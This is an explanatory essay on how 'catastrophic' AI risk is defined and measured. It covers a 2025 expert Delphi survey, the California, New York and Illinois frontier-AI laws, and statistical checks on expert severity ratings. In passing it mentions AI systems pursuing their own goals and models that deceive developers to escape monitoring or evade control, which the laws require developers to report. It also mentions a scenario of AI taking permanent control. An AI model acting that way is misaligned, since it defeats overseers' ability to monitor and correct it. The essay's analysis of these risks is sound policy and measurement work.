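CARMA's table has separate columns for deaths and dollars, and its thresholds for the two are sometimes inconsistent. In September 2025, AI experts from 37 countries began answering a survey built on a similar table. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Also in September 2025, California defined "catastrophic risk" in law, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

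### Three rounds of answers

The researchers, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, the kind of repeated consultation that inspired CARMA's procedure for teams. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

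For each risk and under each of two scenarios, experts divided 100 points among five bands (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description vague because they thought a figure such as a share of national income would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

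In October and November, the experts saw anonymous comments and charts of the previous round's answers. The form already contained their own earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Among those who changed their answers, one raised their rating of AI users' vulnerability to privacy breaches to the highest level, and another gave regulators more responsibility "after further reflection". A third expert insisted that every group was highly vulnerable to false information, whether or not the others agreed.

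The main article doesn't report how much the experts' probabilities of catastrophe changed between rounds, although the team has published its data. It does say that the experts still disagreed sharply about those probabilities, most of all for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals.

### The main results

The study ranked the risks by average severity. These are the top five, with the average probability that each would cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

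| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Even with pragmatic mitigations, environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing the risks.

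Risks with similar severity scores can differ widely in how likely experts think they are to cause a catastrophe. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, explains that the severity bands count as 1 to 5 and that the score is their average, weighted by probability. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "negligible" to "minor" therefore raises the score by 0.1, as much as moving them from "severe" to "catastrophic". False information scores 3.44 and dangerous capabilities 3.49, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities about 1.7 times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

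The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different draw of similar experts. They don't cover errors the experts share, or differences in how they understood the question. Saeri and colleagues mention that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. As in the OECD survey, the experts may also be divided in ways the averages don't show. An average of 21.6 percent could come from a fifth of the experts answering 80 percent and the rest 7 percent.

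The interval for false information extends below 10 percent, so its place among the 18 risks is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10 percent line as a convenience for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity table could move individual risks across it.

They also warn readers not to combine the 18 figures, and the experts did not estimate the total. The risks overlap. A biological weapon made with an AI system's help, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the overlap were complete, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5 percent. If 18 risks were instead independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent.

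### The easiest way into the top band

The severity table has ten columns, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. According to MIT FutureTech, if a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest band that applied. A million deaths was therefore enough for a "catastrophic" rating, but a risk could also qualify through another kind of harm.

With an either/or threshold like this, the probability of reaching the band is at least as high as the probability of its likeliest route:

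max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …) ≤ P(catastrophic) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + …

Suppose an expert gives a certain AI risk a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, a 12 percent chance of costing $100 billion and a 4 percent chance of destroying democracy worldwide. Her answer for the chance of at least one of these harms should be between 12 and 17 percent, depending on how often they would occur together. A colleague who reverses the first two figures should give an answer in the same range, even though he thinks a million deaths twelve times as likely as she does. Readers cannot tell from the published averages which of these views an expert held.

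The dollar threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold. Several natural disasters have caused more than $100 billion in damage while killing far fewer than a million people. The damage figures below are not adjusted for inflation. The hurricane figures come from the US weather service, and the figure for Japan comes from the Japanese government's first estimate.

| Disaster | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
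|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 1,400–1,800 | $125 billion | $70–90 million |
| Japanese earthquake and tsunami, 2011 | about 18,500, including the missing | about $210 billion | $11 million |
| Hurricane Harvey, 2017 | about 100 | $125 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | about 150 | $113 billion | $750 million |

All four disasters would still count as catastrophic, even though the Japanese disaster, by far the deadliest, killed less than 2 percent of the number in the physical harm column.

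Each of the four five-year periods from 2005 to 2024 included one of these disasters. An expert who applied the same table to natural disasters would therefore have to assign a very high probability to a "catastrophic" one in the next five years, far above the experts' figure for any AI risk. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on a forum, a reader asked how the probabilities would compare if they covered all causes, not just AI. For financial losses, the probability from storms and earthquakes alone would exceed 21.5 percent.

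The table also doesn't specify whether the $100 billion has to come from one event. The question was about harm over five years, and at least one expert seems to have divided the sum by five. In a comment on false information, this expert wrote that scams already cost far more than "the catastrophic $20B level" each year. (The same comment put Australia's losses at around $10 billion a year, while the country's National Anti-Scam Centre counted about 2 billion Australian dollars in reported losses for 2024.) A comment on discrimination also used a threshold of $20 billion a year. On this reading, five years of ordinary fraud counts as a catastrophe, as does a plague that kills a million people. Experts with the same beliefs about AI would have given lower probabilities if they imagined a single disaster.

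Some of the other columns also make the catastrophic level easy to reach. The example of catastrophic infrastructure damage is "multiple countries without power". The blackout that hit almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day in April 2025 fits that example, but it hardly fits the "continental to global infrastructure collapse" that the example is supposed to illustrate. An expert could defend rating the blackout as catastrophic or as something less.

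### A hundred thousand dollars per death

The implied exchange rate check used on CARMA's table works here as well. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death.

| Band | Deaths, from | Financial loss, from | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

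American agencies value a death at roughly $10 million, a hundred times the rate in the top band. At $10 million per death, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and a loss of $10 trillion to a million. Even at the $1 million per death that the table uses in its lower bands, the catastrophic threshold would have been $1 trillion.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the reference points in different columns may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If they are right, and the agencies are right about the value of a life, the top band's mildest harms are equivalent to 10,000 deaths, while permanent authoritarian rule, one of its named examples, is equivalent to 100 million.

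The top band was even easier to reach in the first draft, where it began at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud and found this too low compared with the other bands. Some risks, such as cybercrime, were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, and other work on global catastrophes tended to start at $100 billion or more. The team therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion, but the severe band still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls in no band.

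A risk that costs $10 billion a year costs $50 billion over the five years the survey covers, so the level of damage that persuaded the team to raise the threshold falls inside this gap. Saeri and colleagues explain that a sixth band would have made the survey more tiring, but they could have closed the gap without one by extending the severe band to $100 billion.

The team adapted its table from two earlier works. One is *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which provides a framework for classifying tangible and intangible harms from AI. The other is a set of severity scales that Simon Mylius, an engineer who studies AI incidents, published in 2024. The draft's bands still met at $10 billion, so the gap did not come from either work.

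### Where other definitions begin

Three American states have put the word "catastrophic" into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

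Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York now uses the same definition as California. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 used the term "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this with the graver term "catastrophic risk" and lowered the number of people to 50. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

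Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026)). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the definition almost word for word, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three "virtually identical".

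The number 50 seems to have come more from negotiation than from any reference event. An earlier draft of SB 53 also set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, which uses the term "critical risk", does the same. New York's legislators explained the purpose of their law in ten findings, none of which mentions the number 50.

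Companies and governments have their own thresholds. The December 2023 first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used the term "catastrophic risk". The April 2025 version uses "severe harm" instead, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The British government's National Risk Register sorts emergencies into five bands of impact and calls the highest "catastrophic".

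| Definition | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York RAISE Act, final version signed March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
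| UK National Risk Register, 2023 edition | Catastrophic impact | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Catastrophic | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Catastrophe | At least 10% of humanity dead within five years, about 800 million | None |

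The threshold number of people is 16 million times as high in the forecasting tournament as in the state laws, while the dollar thresholds differ by a factor of a few hundred at most, so the implied exchange rates vary widely. The state laws equate one death or serious injury with $20 million. OpenAI's wording implies roughly $100 million per death, a thousand times the Delphi study's rate. OpenAI and the Delphi study use similar dollar thresholds, so this difference comes almost entirely from the number of deaths.

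The British register scores several kinds of impact and combines them into one level, so a large financial loss doesn't automatically put an emergency in the top band. The register also covers only one country, with 68 million people. A thousand deaths there is proportionally the same as about 120,000 worldwide, which is still well below the Delphi study's million deaths.

Suppose that an AI system helped someone make a chemical weapon that killed 300 people. The attack would be catastrophic under the three states' definitions. Its death toll would be significant on the British register's scale, severe on the Delphi study's and tragic on CARMA's. The attack would fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm unless it also gravely injured many more people, and the tournament's forecasters would not have counted it.

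### Why a law can start at 50 people

The low number makes sense because none of the duties in these laws stops a company from releasing anything. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also summarise its assessments when it releases a new model, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using its models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's text adds a yearly independent audit from 2028.

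A sensible threshold for a duty depends on the cost of the duty as well as the severity of the harm. At the agencies' rate, the paperwork would be worth $10 million a year to a company if it prevented an average of one death a year. A rule that forced a company to withdraw its best model might cost billions, so legislators could reasonably reserve it for much larger dangers. The same people can therefore set a much lower threshold for requiring a report than for imposing a ban.

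Regulators also need events to learn from, and a law that applied only to disasters with a million deaths might never produce a report. The New York State Senate argues in its findings that early reporting lets the government keep watch as new capabilities emerge. The reporting duty begins well below 50 people. A developer must tell the state within 72 hours if it loses control of a model and one person is injured. Even if nobody has been hurt, it must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. Reactor regulators get a similar benefit from tracking core damage.

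Low thresholds are also easier to apply. When companies and courts decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", they can compare 50 deaths with plane crashes, factory explosions and terrorist attacks, which investigators know how to trace to their causes, but nobody has comparable experience with a technology that kills a million people.

The laws offset their low threshold with a narrow list of causes. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The laws exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. California also exempted losses in share value, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection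 Committee. This exemption matters because such losses can far exceed the $1 billion threshold. On one day in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model.

Many of the Delphi study's catastrophes therefore fall outside all three laws, however large they are, so a company could comply without assessing them. Mass unemployment and environmental harm from data centres are not on the list of causes, although both stayed above 10 percent with pragmatic mitigations. Nor is a cyberattack that people direct with an AI system's help, unless the system also escapes someone's control. Most of the ordinary fraud that worried some experts would fail the single-incident test.

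The drawback of such a low threshold is that, above it, the legal definition doesn't distinguish between a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of human extinction. A company could spend most of its effort on the smaller danger because it is easier to assess. The laws allow companies to describe "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their plans, so a company could address this problem by adding higher bands of its own, with stricter safeguards for each.

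### When both meanings share a word

Differences in how studies define catastrophe can look like a trend or a contradiction in their forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The Delphi experts' highest figure for roughly the same date is 21.5 percent, at least 60 times as high. But the tournament's definition required about 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial losses. Experts may also have become far more alarmed in the three years between the studies, but the two figures alone can't show that. Saeri and colleagues note the difference in deaths in a footnote.

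They also describe their results as broadly in line with forecasting websites, to within a factor of ten. They cite a Metaculus question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its death threshold is a thousandth of theirs and its money threshold is twice as high, so rough agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that either is accurate.

The word is more misleading when people compare the study's probabilities with limits on acceptable risk. MIT's Sloan business school summarised the results under a heading that says catastrophic AI risks are "far above standard tolerability thresholds". Saeri and colleagues make the same argument, citing guidelines for American dams among others. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, and no dam regulator would accept that for an event that kills a million people, or even a hundred. But those guidelines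 depend heavily on how many people a failure would kill, and the study's 10 percent may largely reflect events that cause financial losses rather than deaths. The experts may well think AI is intolerably dangerous by the standards used for dams, but their answers don't show it because nobody asked them about deaths separately.

The laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the head of an AI company told reporters that a new model posed no catastrophic risk, meaning that it would not end civilisation. If the company's own tests had found that the model could help someone kill 300 people with a chemical weapon, the statement would be false under the legal definition. The laws excuse good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a court might have to decide whether it was reasonable to use the everyday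 meaning.

Readers can infer little about the size of a harm from the word "catastrophic." The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, mistakenly reported SB 315's property threshold as $1 million instead of $1 billion. A reader who knew only that the law dealt with "catastrophic risk" might have found $1 million surprisingly low, but could not have known that the correct figure was a thousand times higher.

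Legislators could have avoided some of the confusion by keeping New York's earlier term, "critical harm", and leaving "catastrophic" to people who study global disasters. It is probably too late now that three states use the same definition. Writers can still print the number beside the word, as in "catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion)", a practice that helped readers of the IPCC's reports. Surveys need a larger change, because clearer labels can't separate answers about deaths from answers about financial losses once the form has combined them. Researchers who repeat the Delphi study could ask separately for the probability of a million deaths and the probability of $100 billion in losses, though this would make the form longer.

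## Checking bands by comparing hazards and raters

The experts in the Delphi study sorted AI risks into bands. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check their answers against, but researchers can still check whether such answers are consistent. An expert who puts one danger in a higher band than another should also call it worse when asked to compare the two directly. And if a panel finds a risk catastrophic, that result shouldn't depend on which members rated it. Like the arithmetic checks on CARMA's table, these tests don't require knowing the true risk. They can expose bad ratings, but ratings that pass may still be wrong.

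### Which of two is worse

In a *paired comparison*, an expert sees two hazards and says only which is worse. The expert doesn't have to decide what "severe" means, so two people who use the word differently can still give the same answer. But the Delphi study's 24 risks make 276 pairs, which is too many for one sitting, though a panel can divide them up.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual way of turning such choices into a scale in 1952. Each hazard *i* has a position θᵢ on the scale, and the probability that an expert calls hazard *i* worse than hazard *j* is

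P(*i* over *j*) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

If two hazards are at the same position, experts pick each one half the time. The further apart they are, the more often experts pick the higher one. Chess ratings are based on the same idea, with players in place of hazards.

In an invented example, a panel of 45 experts first places two imagined AI disasters in CARMA's death bands. It puts an AI-run attack on power grids in level 4 (at least 40,000 deaths) and a flaw in the AI software that hospitals use to set drug doses in level 3 (at least 700). The experts then compare these two with each other and with two past disasters, a flood that killed 1,000 people and a famine that killed a million. The form lists the past disasters by name, without their death tolls. Each cell below gives the number of experts who called the disaster in the row worse than the one in the column.

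| | Flood | Grid attack | Dosing flaw | Famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | – | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Grid attack | 30 | – | 15 | 9 |
| Dosing flaw | 36 | 30 | – | 15 |
| Famine | 40 | 36 | 30 | – |

The grid attack beat the flood by 30 to 15, so its e^θ is twice the flood's. The dosing flaw's e^θ is four times the flood's, and the famine's is eight times. If the flood is at 0, the grid attack is at 0.69, the dosing flaw at 1.39 and the famine at 2.08, which are the natural logarithms of 2, 4 and 8. These made-up numbers were chosen to fit the formula exactly. With real answers, a computer would look for the positions that make the observed choices most probable.

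The dosing flaw ranks above the grid attack in the direct comparison, although the same experts had put it in a lower band. If the panel were evenly divided between the two, chance would produce a split as lopsided as 30 to 15 only about 4 percent of the time. So the contradiction is probably real, but the choices don't show which answer to believe. The experts may have given the grid attack a high band because it sounds dramatic, or they may have been thinking of deaths when they chose a band and of something else when they compared the pair. Someone would have to ask them to find out.

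Most people can make the same mistake in a direct comparison. In the 1978 study of causes of death discussed earlier, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of causes. About 80 percent thought an American was more likely to die in an accident than from a stroke, although strokes killed nearly twice as many people as all accidents combined. A scale built from those answers would look orderly but rank the two causes in the wrong order.

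### Counting circular choices

An expert's choices can contradict each other without any bands being involved. Suppose one of the 45 calls the grid attack worse than the dosing flaw, the dosing flaw worse than the flood, and the flood worse than the grid attack. No ranking fits all three choices. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out in 1940 how to count such circles from the number of times *a* that an expert calls each hazard the worse one. With *n* hazards, the number of circles is

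*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − ½ Σ *a*(*a* − 1).

The first term is the number of ways to choose three hazards, which is 4 when there are four hazards. An expert with a consistent ranking picks the hazards as worse 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, so the second term is ½(6 + 2) = 4 and there are no circles. If the expert with the circle also calls the famine worse than everything else, the counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The second term is then 3, which leaves one circle.

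One circle among four hazards means little, because someone who tossed a coin for every answer would average one. The count is more useful on longer lists. Ten hazards contain 120 sets of three, and coin tossing would make about 30 of them circular. An expert with two or three circles is clearly not guessing, but 25 circles is close to what guessing would produce.

Some circles arise because the expert is tired or the hazards are nearly equal. Others arise because the expert changes standards between pairs, judging one by deaths and the next by money. That would be useful to know about a scale like the Delphi study's, where ten kinds of harm can each put a risk in the top band. A panel can also have circular majorities even when every member is consistent. If three experts rank three hazards A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to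 A. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent this, because it gives each hazard a single position.

### What the known hazards can fix

The positions in the example don't correspond to numbers of deaths. Adding 5 to all four would leave every probability unchanged, so paired comparisons alone can show only that the dosing flaw is worse than the grid attack and roughly how clearly the panel thinks so.

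The two past disasters let us convert positions on the scale into deaths. The flood killed 1,000 people and is at 0, while the famine killed a million and is at 2.08. If equal steps on the scale correspond to equal ratios of deaths, each increase of 0.69 means ten times as many deaths. The grid attack then corresponds to about 10,000 deaths and the dosing flaw to about 100,000. This puts the attack at level 3 on CARMA's scale and the flaw at level 4, the reverse of what the panel assigned.

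The assumption of equal steps is the weak point. Two known hazards can't test it, because a straight line fits any two points. A third known disaster, such as one that killed 50,000 people, could show that the line is wrong by falling well away from it.

The method stops working for hazards much worse than the known ones. Suppose the panel adds an AI-made plague to the list, and 44 of the 45 experts call it worse than the famine. The same calculation gives the plague about 290 billion deaths, some 36 times the number of people alive. If all 45 chose it, the formula would have no finite answer. Comparisons show how far apart two hazards are only when experts disagree about which is worse, and they would hardly disagree about whether human extinction is worse than a famine. So known hazards can help place a mid-sized AI disaster on the scale, but not the largest ones.

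Global health researchers faced a milder form of this problem when deciding how bad it is to live with various illnesses. For *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked more than 30,000 people which of two people described to them was healthier. The answers ranked the illnesses and showed how far apart they were, but not where they lay between full health and death. To find that, the team needed questions comparing programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness.

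### Ord's hundred to one

Experts who publish probabilities for different hazards have already compared them. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives his figure for nuclear war as about 1 in 1,000, and reports that he considers climate change equally dangerous if it is much more severe than many expect. By these figures, AI is about a hundred times as dangerous as either.

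A reader can question the ratio between Ord's estimates of existential risk, 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, even though nobody can check either number. On these figures, eliminating the existential risk from nuclear war would benefit humanity as much as cutting AI risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. Some experts would accept that equivalence and others would find it absurd. Either reaction is some evidence about the estimates, even from a person who refuses to give a probability of extinction.

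The forecasting tournament produced a very different ratio. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* calculated it for the superforecasters, and the same division gives the experts' ratio.

| | Nuclear war | AI | AI as a multiple of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, over 100 years from 2020 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 5.1 |
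| Experts in each field, by 2100 | 0.55% | 3% | 5.5 |

The experts' probabilities were seven or eight times the superforecasters', yet both groups thought AI about five times as dangerous as nuclear war. Ord's figure for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', so he differs from them almost entirely about AI. Specialists in different fields made the experts' AI and nuclear estimates, so perhaps none of them believes the resulting ratio. Ord was also estimating something broader than extinction. Someone who expects AI to take permanent control without killing everyone would give AI a higher ratio under his definition than under the tournament's, but such scenarios would need a lot of probability to raise the ratio from about 5 to Ord's 100.

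Ord asks readers not to treat his figures as precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude. If each figure could be about three times too high or too low, the true ratio of AI risk to nuclear war risk could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,000. The tournament's ratio falls outside even that range, so rounding doesn't explain the disagreement.

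Ord's equal rating of nuclear war and climate change can be questioned in the same way, since Turchin and Denkenberger put nuclear war one colour above global warming. Ties can also go out of date. About four years after the book appeared, Ord described in *The Precipice Revisited* how the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had each changed. Anyone who thinks that only one of two tied risks has grown since 2020 should no longer rate them equal.

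Ord's estimate for asteroids, about 1 in a million, can serve as the known hazard on his list, since astronomers can count asteroids. It lets us convert ratios between hazards into probabilities. An expert who accepts it and thinks nuclear war is only 50 times as likely as an asteroid to ruin humanity's future is committed to 1 in 20,000 for nuclear war. But if experts who have read *The Precipice* give the same ratios as Ord, their agreement is only weak support for those ratios. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* warns that people could anchor too strongly on his numbers, and they could anchor on a ratio as easily as on a probability.

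### Raters who score everything high

Some experts put nearly everything in the upper bands, and others in the lower ones. Examiners have long known this problem, which they call *rater severity*, because one candidate may get a strict marker and another a lenient one. It matters most when raters don't all rate the same things. In the Delphi study, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so a risk could move up the ranking because the experts who rated it were gloomy.

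Suppose two experts score three risks from 1 to 5, and each skips one.

| | Weapons | Job losses | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 3 | not rated |
| Expert B | not rated | 1 | 3 |
| Plain average | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| With B's scores raised by 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

By simple average, weapons are the worst of the three risks. But expert B scored job losses two points lower than expert A did. If B scores everything two points lower than A, then A would have given environmental harm a 5, which would make it the worst risk.

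Statisticians do this more carefully with models that descend from the work of Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician. Rasch treated a school test as a contest between pupil and question, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability minus the question's difficulty. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with a pupil on one side and a question on the other. Later versions add the rater. For a scale with several bands,

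log [P(band *k*) / P(band *k* − 1)] = θᵢ + αⱼ − τₖ,

where θᵢ is how bad risk *i* is, αⱼ is how high rater *j* tends to score, and τₖ is how hard it is to get from band *k* − 1 into band *k*. A rater whose α is 0.69 above a colleague's has twice the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring bands, whatever the risk. The computer estimates all the values together, and the θs then give the ranking with each rater's habit taken out.

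This works only if the ratings overlap. If A and B had rated no risk in common and one gave higher ratings, nobody could tell whether that expert was more pessimistic or had rated worse risks. Marbaix and colleagues had this problem with the IPCC's chapter on Australia and New Zealand, because no two chapters had rated the same risks.

A more serious difficulty is that apparent rater severity may reflect beliefs about the world. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of different risks in the tournament were highly correlated. People who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A Rasch-type model would treat much of this correlation as rater severity and subtract it. But Rodriguez and Harris quote Karger's suggestion that the correlation might come from beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world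 is, including whether governments generally respond well to danger. Someone who thinks governments handle every crisis badly has a reason to rate all these risks high, and the model would discard that opinion even though it may be correct.

The gaps between the tournament's groups don't fit either explanation well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measured the gap in percentage points. As a ratio, the experts' figure was roughly eight times the superforecasters' for AI and seven times for nuclear war, which is what we would expect if experts gave uniformly higher numbers. For engineered diseases, though, the experts' median of 1 percent was 100 times the superforecasters' 0.01 percent, so no single correction for each group would remove this gap and the other two.

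Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. A rater who habitually gives high numbers should give them for 2030 as well. Correcting these forecasters for such a habit would take at least two adjustments, one for each period, so the pattern looks a lot like a view about where AI is heading.

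Asking experts about ordinary risks unrelated to the fragility of civilisation, such as bee stings, can help distinguish a habit of giving high numbers from a belief that catastrophic risks are high. Experts who overestimate the ordinary risks too probably have the habit, while those who get them right but still rate AI, disease and war high probably believe their estimates. Accuracy in short-term forecasting has not settled the matter so far. After some of the tournament's questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported correlations close to zero between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

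### Rating the same fictional disasters

Another approach is to have every expert rate some made-up cases on the same scale as the real question. Political scientists and health researchers call these cases *anchoring vignettes* because they give the scale fixed reference points. The term is unrelated to the anchoring effect.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, showed that adjusting for how each person rates the same examples can reverse a comparison. They asked people in parts of China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had, all of whom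 lacked clean drinking water. The most powerless of them, Moses, couldn't vote, thought that nobody in government cared, and "suffers in silence". About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When King and colleagues measured each person's answer against that person's ratings of the five, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

The recoding is simple. Let *y* be a person's answer to the real question, and let *z*₁ to *z*_J be the same person's ratings of the *J* fictional cases, in order from lowest to highest. The new score *C* is

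- 1 if *y* is below *z*₁,
- 2 if *y* equals *z*₁,
- 3 if *y* is between *z*₁ and *z*₂,

and so on up to 2*J* + 1 if *y* is above the last case. The new score ignores the words a person chose and keeps only where the answer fell among the cases.

For AI, the cases could be a chemical leak that kills 200 people and an epidemic that kills 2 million, which makes *J* = 2. Suppose one expert rates the leak 3 on a five-band scale, the epidemic 5 and the risk of losing control of AI 4. Her score is 3 because she places the AI risk between the two cases. A colleague rates the leak 1, the epidemic 2 and the AI risk 3. His score is 5 because he places the AI risk above both. He considers the AI risk worse than the epidemic and she doesn't, even though she gave it a higher rating on the original scale.

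Ties lose information. If an expert puts the leak, the epidemic and the AI risk in the same band, the expert's score could be 2, 3 or 4, with no way to tell which. King and colleagues also treat cases that a person ranks in the wrong order as ties. A scale whose top band starts as low as the Delphi study's would produce many ties at the top.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each person uses the bands the same way for the fictional cases and the real question. It would fail if an expert held AI to a stricter standard than epidemics, for instance because she thinks harm from a company's product is worse than harm from nature. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each case as the same amount of harm, apart from random error, and that all the cases lie on one dimension. "An all-out nuclear war" would fail this test because experts would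 differ on whether to include the famine. A usable case has to specify the harm, for example "4,000 people die in a three-week power cut".

Both assumptions can fail, and one can fail more than the other. *Anchoring Vignettes (2009)*, a guide to the method, explains the correction as subtraction. A person's answer to the real question contains their true view plus a distortion from how they use the scale, while their ratings of the cases contain only a distortion. If the two distortions are identical, subtracting one from the other leaves the true view. If they are only similar, some distortion remains, but usually less than before. The guide's best evidence is a comparison with eye charts. Slovaks saw better than Chinese respondents on the chart, but people's descriptions of their own eyesight gave the opposite order, which the vignettes corrected.

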